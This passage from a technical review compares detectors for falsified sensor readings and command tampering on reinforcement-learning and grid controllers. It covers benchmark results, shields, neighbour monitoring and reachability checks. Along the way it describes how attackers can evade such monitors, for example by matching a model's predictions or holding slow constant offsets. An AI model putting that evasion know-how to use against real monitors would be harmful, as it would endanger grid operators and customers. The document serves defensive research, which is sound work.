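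| Regime switch | Kernel density estimation | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Larger movements at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Stuck engine | Kernel density estimation | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Movements that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Changed response to the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

A regime switch moves the readings to a new average and makes them more variable. It was easy to detect, as were noise, zeros and shuffling. Delayed observations, the closest of the nine anomalies to a replay attack, were much harder to detect. For the changed engine response, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs. CUSUM raised one after an average of 146 steps, the shortest delay for that anomaly, but with an AUROC of 0.470 it was no better than chance at telling the anomaly from normal operation.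 The short delay is therefore little evidence that CUSUM detected the change.

Small changes were also hard to detect. The AUROC of 0.927 for larger movements comes from a test in which every movement was 2.2 times its normal size. When movements were only 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 and its FPR95 was 69.5%.

To test altered observations, Mittag and colleagues ran the controller on clean data and changed the recordings afterwards, so the controller never acted on a false reading. In a real attack, a grid controller would act on false readings, and the effects could appear in any readings the attacker had left alone. The benchmark therefore excludes some evidence that a real monitor might have.

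The engine faults did affect the controller during the run. Kernel density estimation was best at detecting the stuck engine because the lander soon reached unusual states, not because it detected that the engine had not responded to a command. On a feeder, such a detector might flag command tampering only after voltages had become abnormal.

### Comparing data from the same time step

Detectors can appear to work simply because their scores change over time. To show this, Mittag and colleagues took clean runs and labelled everything after step 166 as anomalous. Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.812, although nothing had happened at that step.

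*Matched-time scoring* avoids this error. The researchers run the simulator twice with the same random seed, once with the anomaly and once without. They compare scores from the same time step in both runs, instead of comparing scores from before and after the anomaly began. Matched-time scoring reduced the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539 and that of PEDM from 0.935 to 0.874.

Grid data also needs matched-time scoring because the daily cycle of load and solar output can both hide and imitate attacks. Suppose a detector's score is normally 1 at night and 3 in the afternoon. An attack that doubled the night score to 2 would still score lower than a normal afternoon, but the detector's AUROC for that attack would be 1 under matched-time scoring.

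The daily cycle also affects alarms during operation. If errors were normally one standard deviation higher in the afternoon, a CUSUM monitor that used one average for the whole day would tend to raise an alarm about ten samples into every afternoon.

In a grid simulator, researchers can rerun a day with the same weather and demand, with and without an attack. A utility can't do this on a real feeder. It could compare the readings with those from the same hour on similar days, but that takes a lot of data. Dividing a year of hourly readings by hour, season, and weekday or weekend creates 192 groups averaging about 46 readings each. That is enough to estimate an average, but not to set a threshold at the 99th percentile.

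### Fifteen detectors in six environments

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew extended the comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested fifteen detectors on LunarLander, a swinging two-link arm, three simulated walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the game Breakout. They trained ten separate controllers for each environment, which showed how much results varied between controllers.

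Their proposed detector, ACTI, combines a forward model of the next state with a backward model that infers the previous state from the next one. Its basic quantity is

*i*(*t*) = log *q*_f(*s*(*t*+1) | *s*(*t*), *a*(*t*)) − log *q*_r(*s*(*t*) | *s*(*t*+1), *a*(*t*))

where *q*_f and *q*_r are the probability densities that the forward and backward models assign to what happened. The idea was that some normal steps are hard to predict in either direction, and subtracting would cancel out that shared difficulty. ACTI then measures how far *i*(*t*) is from its clean average for that time step, in standard deviations, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

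| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |

ACTI had the highest AUROC of all fifteen detectors, but its backward model had no demonstrated benefit. A version with only the forward model had an AUROC about 0.002 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant, and raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. The researchers recommend the simpler version.

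Averaging over time helped more. At middle severity, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added four steps of delay. Comparing each score with the clean average for its own time step, instead of one overall average, added 0.009 to the AUROC and cut the delay by 16 steps. The grid equivalent would be a separate baseline for each hour of the day.

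Including the controller's action in the models added only 0.010. The gain had appeared to be 0.09 in a pilot with one controller and no matched-time scoring. The researchers suggest the real gain was small because their controllers nearly always chose the same action in a given state, so the action added little information.

The AUROC of 0.958 covers only four anomalies: noise, zeros, regime switches and stuck actuators. The researchers set the severity levels before looking at any detector results, and included in the main comparison only anomalies whose severity they could control in all six environments. This excluded delayed observations and changed responses to actions, the hardest anomalies in the first benchmark, because the researchers could control the severity of each in only two environments. In the two where they could test delays, ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68.

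The alarm thresholds were also loose for a control room. Most detectors raised alarms on about 5% of clean steps, which would mean more than one false alarm a day on an hourly controller. ACTI's average delay of 11.1 steps is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19. However, ACTI's average includes very weak anomalies, which are slower to detect.

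### Two statistics instead of a model

DEXTER, the detector proposed in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, calculates 794 statistics for each measurement over a window of recent steps. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced these to two. One is the average over the last ten steps. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the rest of the window:

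similarity = *c* exp(−*d*/σ²)

where *d* is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and the other nine, and *c* and σ are constants. If nine voltage readings are 1.00 and the latest is 1.05, *d* is 9 × 0.05², or 0.0225. With *c* = 1.5, as in the study, and σ² = 0.01, the similarity falls from 1.5 to about 0.16. DEEDEE checks each measurement separately for unusual combinations of the two statistics, using a standard outlier detector called an isolation forest, and averages the results.

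Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE with sensor errors that carried over from one step to the next, which may be more realistic than independent noise. When the controller balanced a pole on a cart, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for PEDM. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, DEEDEE's was 0.77 to 0.87 and PEDM's was 0.50 to 0.87.

The text says DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 of these tests, but the results table shows PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM also did much better on four of five severe faults in the robot arm's actions or physics, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE. A detector that uses only recent readings can recognize an unusual pattern but cannot check whether the arm responded correctly to a command.

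Aljaafari and colleagues labelled the steps before each anomaly as normal and those after it as anomalous. They therefore did not compare normal and anomalous steps at the same times in a run, so natural changes during a run may have affected the AUROCs.

DEEDEE took about two seconds to train, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Speed matters less on a slow grid controller. In the fifteen-detector comparison, DEXTER typically needed 18 milliseconds to score a step. That is easily fast enough for SCADA polls but might be too slow for a PMU that sends 120 samples a second.

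### From robots to a feeder

A dynamics model could work better on batteries and transformer taps than the benchmark results suggest, because their next state follows almost exactly from the command. However, an attacker who could alter a battery's telemetry could also report the charge the model expected. For example, if a half-full 2 MWh battery discharged at 0.5 MW for an hour, the attacker would report a charge of about 25%, ignoring losses.

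Voltages are harder to predict because they also depend on loads, which the controller may not observe. Load forecasts or measurements from other meters could narrow the range of plausible voltages.

CUSUM could also transfer if the falsification produces a lasting error. When a model starts each prediction from the last reported voltage, a constant falsification may cause an error only at the first step, because later predictions start from the falsified value. Predicting the voltage from weather, commands and trusted meters would avoid this. A digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment, could supply such predictions in place of a learned model.

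Robots and grids also differ in the number of measurements. The largest robot observation in the fifteen-detector comparison had 45 numbers, whereas Zhang's simulated feeder had 907 buses. Suppose a detector adds up the squared errors of 300 independent measurements, each in units of its own standard deviation. The total is normally about 300, with a standard deviation of about 24. Falsifying one measurement by four standard deviations adds only 16 on average, which is easy to miss.

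Checking each measurement separately, with a limit of three standard deviations, would catch that falsification 84% of the time, but would also produce about 0.8 false alarms per time step. Grid measurements are correlated, since voltages on the same feeder tend to rise and fall together. A model that learned these patterns could detect one voltage moving without its neighbours, but would need enough clean data to estimate the correlations accurately.

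*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) reports a similar false-alarm problem with an RL agent that defended a simulated computer network. A monitor used training data to estimate the probability of each change in the network. When it flagged only changes that had never occurred in training, it raised false alarms in 1.5% of 100-step episodes against one type of intruder and 0.1% against another. When it also flagged changes with an estimated probability below 0.00001, those figures rose to 100% and 78%.

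The monitor in that study detected an intruder's change of strategy one step later. But the intruder was not trying to avoid the monitor, and the anomalies in the robot and game benchmarks were faults or random disturbances. An attacker who had a copy of a feeder's dynamics model could choose false readings close to the model's predictions. The illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues similarly imitated normal sequences on simulated robots.

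## Checking the controller's action before it is sent

An attacker who imitates normal readings well enough can evade a detector that examines only the readings. But false readings do harm only if they change what the controller does, so a monitor can also examine the proposed action. Some checks block any action that looks dangerous, whatever caused it, while others look for actions that are unusual for that controller.

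Only one of the studies below tested an RL-trained controller on a grid, and that controller was a grid-protection agent. The other learned controllers played games or moved simulated robots, and the other grid results come from conventional droop control. None of the studies measured how often a safety filter on an RL voltage controller intervenes when the data are false, or how many violations it then misses.

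### Equipment limits

The simplest check compares a command with the equipment's ratings. An inverter's rating *s* limits the combination of its active power *p*, which does useful work, and its reactive power *q*, which it can adjust to raise or lower the voltage. The most reactive power it can supply at any moment is

*q*ₘₐₓ = √(*s*² − *p*²)

A 100 kVA inverter that is delivering 80 kW can supply up to 60 kvar, so the check would reject or trim a command for 75 kvar. According to *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, external programs can read a modern inverter's ratings and measurements as often as once a second. If an attacker changed the reported 80 kW to 60 kW, the check would allow up to 80 kvar, which could overload the inverter by 13%. An inverter that applies the limit itself, using its own internal measurements, avoids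 this problem.

A check can also limit how fast a setting changes. The droop-controlled inverters that Rafy and colleagues simulated could change their reactive power by at most 5% of the available amount per minute. At that rate, the inverter in the example would need 20 minutes to go from zero to 60 kvar. The simulated attacks lasted four hours, so this limit could delay the full effect of a wrong command but not prevent it.

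Limits work even when the tampering goes undetected. In that study, an average of 99.6% of the buses stayed within 5% of nominal voltage during the attacks, with no attack detection. The inverters' limits may have contributed, but the ten inverters may also have had too little influence on the feeder to do more damage.

An RL controller often cannot propose an illegal setting. PowerGym's controller chooses among 33 tap positions, all of which are legal, so a check on the position would never block anything. A limit on tap movements is more useful. Suppose again that the true voltage is 0.96, the falsified reading is 1.06, and each tap step changes the voltage by about 0.006. If the controller lowers the tap by four steps, the true voltage falls to about 0.935. With a limit of one step an hour, the true voltage would be above 0.95 after the first hour and just below it after the second. That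 gives other monitors an extra hour to find the false reading. However, the same limit would also slow the response to a real voltage problem.

### Simulating the effect of an action

A look-ahead check uses a model of the feeder to calculate the voltages that a proposed action would produce. If any voltage would leave the permitted band, the check blocks the action or replaces it with a milder one. For example, suppose the upper limit is 1.05 per unit, a bus is at 1.04, and each megawatt from a nearby battery raises its voltage by 0.04. Discharging at 0.5 MW would bring the bus to 1.06, so the check could reduce the command to 0.25 MW, which would bring it to 1.05.

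The model may not need to be very accurate. Rafy and colleagues used similar sensitivities in monitors that check neighbours' reports rather than block commands. When the sensitivities were wrong by up to 20%, the monitors detected the coordinated attack just as quickly, and their false-alarm rate rose from 10.7% to 12.5%.

RL researchers call a filter that prevents unsafe actions a *shield*. Shields are harder to build for several controllers, because two actions can be safe separately but unsafe together. If two batteries would each raise a bus's voltage from 1.00 to 1.03, discharging both would raise it to about 1.06. According to *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, earlier shields for groups assumed that the controllers could communicate and observe the whole system. The paper's method divides a central shield into separate ones that work without communication.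 On the feeder, each battery's shield could limit the voltage rise it causes to 0.025.

False data can defeat a look-ahead check. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* notes that programs for optimizing voltage depend critically on accurate state estimation, and a look-ahead check has the same dependence. In the example with a true voltage of 0.96 and a reported 1.06, the check would approve lowering the tap by four steps because it would predict a voltage of 1.035. It would also block raising the tap by two steps, which would help by bringing the true voltage to about 0.97, because it would predict 1.07.

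As with the fallback program, calculating the present voltage from load data would avoid this error unless the attacker falsified the loads too.

Designers can also add a safety margin to the check, which can protect against small falsifications but not large ones. If they assume that a reported voltage could be wrong by up to 0.02, they can require predicted voltages to stay between 0.97 and 1.03 instead of between 0.95 and 1.05. For errors of up to 0.035, the size of the coordinated attack in Rafy and colleagues' study, the permitted range would shrink to 0.985–1.015. For errors of up to 0.05, only a predicted voltage of exactly 1.00 would pass.

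### Harmful actions that break no rule

Some harmful actions would pass these checks even if the simulation had accurate data for the current hour. Suppose a feeder relies on a full 2 MWh battery to support its voltage from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m. An attacker falsifies the load forecast so that the controller discharges the battery at 0.5 MW from noon to 4 p.m. The power is within the battery's rating and the midday voltages stay within the allowed band, so every command passes a check that simulates only the next hour. By evening the battery is empty and the voltage falls too low.

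The action might not look unusual, because the controller may also have discharged the battery at midday during cloudy weather. Simulating the whole day could reveal the evening problem, but the simulation would need a forecast, which the attacker may have falsified. A fixed rule that kept 1 MWh in reserve until 5 p.m. would preserve two hours of support without depending on the forecast, but it would restrict the controller on days when discharging early was the right decision.

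In the CityLearn experiments, the attack that more than tripled a house's electricity use only changed which of its 20 normal charging levels the controller selected. Every level it selected was within the battery's rating, so checking actions against that rating would not have caught the attack.

### Comparing actions on predicted and received observations

A harmful but legal action may still differ from what the controller would have done with true readings. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to detect attacks on controllers that played Atari games. A neural network predicted the current video frame from earlier frames and actions. The detector then ran the policy on both the predicted frame and the received one, and raised an alarm if the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets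 of action probabilities was too large.

Here is an invented example for a tap changer:

| Voltage given to the policy | Lower tap | Hold | Raise tap | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted: 0.962 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | – |
| Received: 0.955 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Received: 1.060 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.70 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the small forecasting error in the second row would not raise an alarm, but the falsified reading in the third would. This check ignores prediction errors that barely affect the controller's decision and responds strongly to small errors that change it. This sensitivity could cause false alarms for a controller like the one Chen and colleagues attacked, which gave very similar scores to its top few ways of rerouting power.

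Lin and colleagues tested the method on five games against three kinds of adversarial perturbation, with attacks on half of all time steps. The method compared favourably with three detectors from image recognition, including an autoencoder. It also distinguished attacked periods from normal ones when an attack lasted 200 frames. After an alarm, the controller could use the predicted frame in place of the received one, which preserved much of its performance.

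The researchers measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common attacks are. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of 95% when half of all steps are under attack, but about 2% when one step in 1,000 is.

The method also needs accurate predictions. In the game Pong, versions with less accurate frame prediction were worse at detecting attacks. The attackers knew the policy but not the detector. Lin and colleagues argue that even an attacker who knew about the detector would struggle, because the prediction uses stored frames that the attacker can no longer change. The attacker would have to start earlier and falsify more frames, which would make the attack easier to notice. But on a feeder, a constant offset held for days could get past this check, as it could get past PEDM.

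*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) uses a simpler method that does not need to predict the observation. It compares how often each action follows another with how often this happens in normal play. In the game Freeway, this detector had perfect precision and recall (detection rate) in 12 of 15 test setups. An attacker who knew about it could avoid it by altering observations less often. The method would also need a long time to collect evidence on an hourly feeder controller, which produces only 23 pairs of consecutive actions a day.

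### Monitoring neighbouring controllers

Controllers that share a feeder can monitor each other. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that command tampering can often bypass defences that examine observations. A neighbouring controller can detect the resulting behaviour whether the attacker changed the observation or the command. However, it usually sees the action only after it has happened, so it can shorten an attack but not prevent the first harmful action.

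Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network for each controller to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. For each action *a* that a teammate takes, the detector calculates

*z* = log [*p*(*a*) / *p*ₘₐₓ]

where *p*(*a*) is the predicted probability of that action and *p*ₘₐₓ is the probability of the most likely one. It then averages *z* over time and raises an alarm when the average is too low. Suppose one battery's controller expects its neighbour to charge with probability 0.70, stay idle with probability 0.25 and discharge with probability 0.05. Charging scores 0, staying idle scores −1.03, and discharging scores −2.64. Dividing by the highest probability makes the score less severe when the prediction itself is uncertain.

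The researchers tested this on two StarCraft battles, a chasing game and a food-gathering game. The AUROC was between 0.979 and 1 when an attacker chose one agent's actions to do as much harm as possible, and between 0.873 and 0.999 when the attacker falsified that agent's observations. In one StarCraft battle, which lasted up to 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than ten steps on average with almost no false alarms.

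These AUROCs come from a version that averages the score over the whole game so far. A grid controller runs continuously, so this average would barely change if an attack began after months of normal operation. Averaging over a shorter window would respond more to the attack, but in the StarCraft test, windows that were too short slowed detection at a 1% false-alarm rate because they required a stricter threshold.

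Attackers who knew about the detector could usually avoid it only by doing less harm. The exception was the food-gathering game, where one attack did as much harm as the strongest attack but was detected only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may have had too little information about each other, or that the task needed such precise cooperation that a small deviation could ruin it.

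Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as a battery's power. Each controller predicts a Gaussian distribution for its neighbour's action, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the score becomes

*z* = −½ (*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)

If the prediction is right and the action consists of *d* numbers, *z* has a mean of −*d*/2 and a variance of *d*/2 in every situation. A CUSUM rule can therefore add up departures from that mean. If the predicted battery power is 0.20 MW with a standard deviation of 0.05 MW, a command of 0.35 MW gives *z* = −4.5, which is 5.7 standard deviations of *z* below its usual mean of −0.5.

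The detector also checks for scores that are too high. If the neighbour's power were always exactly 0.20 MW, *z* would always be 0. With a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the sum would raise an alarm after about 25 steps. The two-sided residual test for false data generated by neural networks also flags an unusually good fit.

The next table gives results from four simulated environments: a group of walking robots, two chasing games and a game in which pistons move a ball. The last column compares the team reward lost in each attack with the loss from the most damaging attack.

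| Attack on one controller's actions | AUROC | Share of maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging | 0.993–0.999 | 100% |
| Trained to avoid the detector | 0.876–0.992 | 61–99% |
| Random actions | 0.677–0.997 | 18–91% |
| Small changes to normal actions | 0.581–0.884 | 9–32% |

Kazari and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection. In one of the chasing games, random actions caused 66% of the maximum loss, but the AUROC was only 0.677. For the walking robots, small changes caused 32% of the maximum loss with an AUROC of 0.674.

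None of these environments was a grid. Neighbouring controllers on a feeder often have similar weather and voltages, which could make their actions easier to predict. But if they all receive data from the same control centre, one falsification could mislead both the monitor and the controller it checks, and the harmful action might then match what the monitor predicts.

Detecting a neighbour's false data also does not guarantee much protection. In Rafy and colleagues' study, the response reduced the control cost resulting from the coordinated attack by only about 3%, compared with 26% for a constant false reading at a single bus.

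### Checking a policy's possible outputs in advance

Designers can also examine a policy before it goes into service. *Reachability analysis* calculates every output that a neural network could produce from a given range of inputs. Suppose a simple policy sets a battery's charging power, in megawatts, from one voltage reading *v*:

power = max(0, 10(*v* − 1.02)) − max(0, 10(0.98 − *v*))

A negative output means the battery is discharging. For readings between 0.93 and 1.07, the output is always between −0.5 and 0.5 MW, which is within the battery's rating. For readings up to 1.10, it can reach 0.8 MW, so the analysis would find a *counterexample*, an input that pushes the output past the limit. The analysis covers every reading in the range, whether genuine or tampered with.

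In a common type of neural network, each neuron outputs either zero or its input, like the max(0, …) terms here. If an input range includes both cases, the method splits the range and analyzes each part separately. The number of parts can grow quickly in a large network.

Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, applied this analysis to an RL agent that protects a transmission grid by disconnecting loads, generators or lines. They also gave each generator an anomaly-detection unit that predicted the generator's output. The unit used a model with 19 variables, such as rotor angle, currents and frequency, and raised an alarm if the residuals over a short window were too large. The agent received these residuals along with line flows, frequencies and other measurements.

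The tests used real-time simulations of grids with 14, 37 and 39 buses, with the agent running on a separate laptop. Attackers switched household appliances on and off, falsified power readings or took over circuit breakers. On the 14-bus grid, the residuals crossed the alarm threshold in all four attacks shown. In one attack on the 39-bus grid, conventional protection disconnected all generation after 2.5 seconds, whereas the agent disconnected 15% after 1.1 seconds and brought the frequency back into the safe range.

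Maiti and Dey do not report a false-alarm rate, although a false alarm could cut off customers unnecessarily. In one attack on the 14-bus grid, the agent responded to high residuals by disconnecting 10% of generation and 5% of load while the frequency was still safe. A faulty sensor that produced similar residuals might trigger the same response. Maiti and Dey also trained and tested the agent on the same types of attack, one at a time, so the tests give little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar or combined attacks.

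The reachability analysis took 20 minutes. Maiti and Dey first defined safe operation as a frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, and the analysis found counterexamples. They then widened the range to 58–62 Hz, outside which they expected damage to customers' equipment, and the analysis found no counterexamples. The wider range includes serious disturbances, because utilities start disconnecting customers at 59.3 Hz under the conventional protection rules in their study.

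It is also unclear what the analysis proved. The network's outputs are protection actions, but the safety limits are frequencies, and Maiti and Dey do not explain how they converted one into the other. To prove that frequencies stay safe, the analysis would need to include the grid's response to each action. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) develops a framework for verifying that feeders with droop control stay safe under simultaneous attacks on sensors and equipment. However, a droop rule is a short formula, whereas a neural network policy can have hundreds of neurons that the analysis may need to split.

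## Grid attack detectors tested without a learned controller

Most published detection rates for falsified grid data come from monitors that protect state estimation or conventional controllers. None of the studies below tested a detector on a grid controller trained with RL, although several used RL to train the attacker or the detector.

### How the data split changes the score

Researchers usually test a detector by training it on one part of a dataset and scoring it on the rest. If they shuffle the recordings first, a moment in the test set can have its immediate neighbours in the training set. Neighbouring moments are often almost identical, so the detector can score well by recognizing near-copies, a problem known as *data leakage*.

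Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, using a public dataset that pairs network traffic with electrical measurements. The recordings cover normal operation and five attacks: false data injection, ransomware, password guessing and two ways of keeping remote access to a device. They divided the recordings into 1,529 half-second windows, each summarized by 34 numbers such as average voltage and packet count. Their detector was a random forest, which combined the votes of 300 decision trees. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six classes.

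| Data split | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.96 |
| Blocks of time kept together | 0.93 |
| Train on earlier data, test on the next block (average of eight tests) | 0.88 |
| Train on the first 75%, test on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Leakage explains the first drop (0.03). The larger drops occurred because the later data differed from the earlier data, as it would for a detector in use.

Four other types of model also scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower in the eight chronological tests than on shuffled data. A neural network that read five consecutive windows scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, but also dropped the most, to 0.87. All the models except the simplest, a linear one, scored within 0.03 of each other in the chronological tests, so the way the data was split affected the scores more than the type of model did.

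Even the chronological scores may be too high. Each attack comes from a separate recording session, so a detector could learn to recognize the session instead of the attack. The two most influential features were the number and total size of packets, which can vary between sessions for reasons unrelated to the attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores on this dataset as an upper bound.

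In one test, the detector had an F1 score of 1.00 for false data injection, but the injected data made the current fluctuate far more than normal, which a careful attacker would avoid. The detector also labelled 9% of normal windows as attacks, which at two windows a second is a false alarm every five or six seconds.

### Small changes chosen by an attacker

Hoque and colleagues tested small changes chosen by an attacker, rather than ordinary sensor noise. The attacker could shift each electrical feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The detector's macro-F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.79 when the attacker tried random changes and kept the most damaging, and to 0.67 when the attacker adapted them to the detector's responses. It fell to 0.34 when the attacker could also change the network features. Training the detector on attacked examples raised the three scores under attack to 0.93, 0.82 and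 0.55.

In another defence, *randomized smoothing*, the detector classifies many copies of each window with added noise and takes a majority vote. This raised the score against the adaptive attacker from 0.67 to 0.80, with a false-alarm rate of 9.1%. The ordinary detector had about the same rate, mislabelling 9% of normal windows, though Hoque and colleagues present the 9.1% as a drawback of smoothing.

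These attacks edited the detector's features directly, and some of the edited features may not correspond to any possible state of a grid. The researchers therefore ran another test on a simulated 14-bus grid, where the attacker was limited to consistent injections, which leave the residual unchanged. A random forest that read the measurements themselves could still recognize many of these attacks, with a macro-F1 of 0.97, presumably because the false states were unusual. The macro-F1 fell to 0.33 when the attacker searched for consistent injections that the detector would accept. In a version where some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of such attacks, or 53% after training on similar ones.

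### Attacks the data could not reveal

A detector cannot find an attack that leaves no trace in the data it reads. Hoque and colleagues showed this with real traffic in IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. Their detector read the packet headers but not the reported values. The data covered 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which contained attacks. The false-alarm rate was 2.4%, or about six in an eight-hour shift.

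| Attack | Attacked windows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked reports | 65 | 98% |
| Replay | 105 | 87% |
| Interception between two devices | 207 | 35% |
| Impersonation of a device | 148 | 32% |
| Changed values | 112 | 11% |

Blocking or replaying messages changes how many arrive and when, but changing a value can leave the headers unchanged. The replay result differs from the one on the LunarLander benchmark, where detectors that read only the observations struggled with delayed data.

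On the simulated 14-bus grid, the researchers compared detectors that used network traffic, residuals or both. The false-alarm rate was about 6% in each case.

| Data used | Abnormal messages | Inconsistent false readings | Consistent false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

With that false-alarm rate, detecting 6% or 7% of attacks is no better than chance. Combining the two sources caught every attack that either could reveal, but did not help detect consistent false readings. The network traffic in this test was simulated, so the test does not independently confirm the result from real traffic.

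### Slow attacks on state estimation

A consistent injection may still break the grid's usual pattern. Suppose the loads in the earlier three-sensor example rise and fall together, so the second angle is always about half the first. If an attacker moves the first angle from 0.10 to 0.30 and leaves the second at 0.05, the residual stays the same but the pair of angles is abnormal.

Hoque and colleagues built a detector on this principle. It learns the main patterns in the estimated voltages and angles during normal operation, then measures how far each new estimate differs from them. They compared it with a detector that predicts the next estimate from the recent trend and applies a CUSUM rule to the errors. In each simulated attack, a false angle grew by a fixed amount at every step. The table shows the share of 50 attacks that each detector detected.

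| Growth per step | 14-bus, trend | 14-bus, pattern | 118-bus, trend | 118-bus, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend detector adapts to a slow attack and starts to predict it. The pattern detector responds to the accumulated error, however slowly it built up, but it still missed about half of the slowest attacks on the 118-bus grid. On the 14-bus grid, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% for the pattern detector and 4.5% for the trend detector. On the 118-bus grid, the rates were 1.1% and 6.7%, respectively.

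These false-alarm rates are per simulated run, not per step. Each run on the 118-bus grid had 40 steps. If a step were a four-second SCADA poll, a rate of 5% per run would mean roughly one false alarm an hour.

An attacker could avoid the pattern detector by changing many buses together the way loads normally change. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. Their load data was synthetic, and real loads may follow more complicated patterns.

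### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of attacks, while an unsupervised one learns only what normal data looks like. *On the Use of Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Kundur, 2023) compares the two on load frequency control, which adjusts generators to keep the grid's frequency near its nominal value. The tests used a conventional controller and a simulation of a small network in rural Ontario.

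Mohamed and Kundur used RL to generate attacks. Their agent falsified frequency readings or switched loads on and off, and earned rewards for making protective relays disconnect a generator. They collected 4,000 records, divided equally among normal operation, failed attacks and two kinds of successful attack, and kept 30% for testing. They trained a supervised detector on all four categories and an unsupervised one, an autoencoder, on normal data.

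| Task | Supervised | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Tell normal operation from attacks | 99.8% | 100% |
| Tell whether a relay would trip | 98.6% | 74.5% |

The autoencoder flagged every attack in the test. Its result in the second row is much worse because that task counts alarms about failed attacks as errors, and failed attacks made up about a quarter of the records. Mohamed and Kundur use failed attacks to represent harmless unusual events, which can cause false alarms in practice. However, a utility would probably want to know about a failed attack too.

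Neither detector raised a false alarm on a normal record, but with only about 300 such records the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%. The attacks may also have been easy to recognize, because the agent generating them could change the reported frequency by up to 0.1 per unit, or 6 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. The supervised detector had trained on attacks from the same agent, so its score does not show how well it would recognize unfamiliar attacks.

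### Detectors trained by reinforcement learning

RL can also train the detector. *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Ogundijo and colleagues, 2018) treats detection as a decision about when to stop watching and raise an alarm. The agent receives a penalty for a false alarm and a smaller one for each step of delay during an attack. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 0.05 for each step of delay, and the agent is 90% sure that an attack is under way. Raising the alarm now has an expected penalty of 0.10, while waiting one more step for evidence has an expected delay penalty of 0.045. The ratio of the two penalties therefore determines how cautious the detector becomes.

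Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024), of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, trained an attacker and a detector against each other in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*. The attacker changed the droop settings of smart inverters, one at a time, to disturb the frequency of a simulated 10-bus grid. Changing these settings is closer to tampering with commands than to falsifying sensor readings. Every 0.06 seconds, the detector decided which bus, if any, was under attack, using the errors of a model that predicted the grid's state. It received a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong one.

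For comparison, the study used an offline detector trained on randomly timed attacks. The table gives the range over five training runs, with the disturbance in the study's own scaled units.

| How the RL detector started | RL detector's accuracy | Offline detector's accuracy | Disturbance to frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 63–77% | 36–61% | 34–52 |
| From the offline detector | 33–46% | 12–33% | 18–22 |

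The detector in the second row faced an attacker that had learned stealthier attacks, which did about half as much damage, so its lower accuracy does not mean that it was worse. Both comparisons favour the RL detectors, because each faced the attacker it had trained with, unlike the offline detector.

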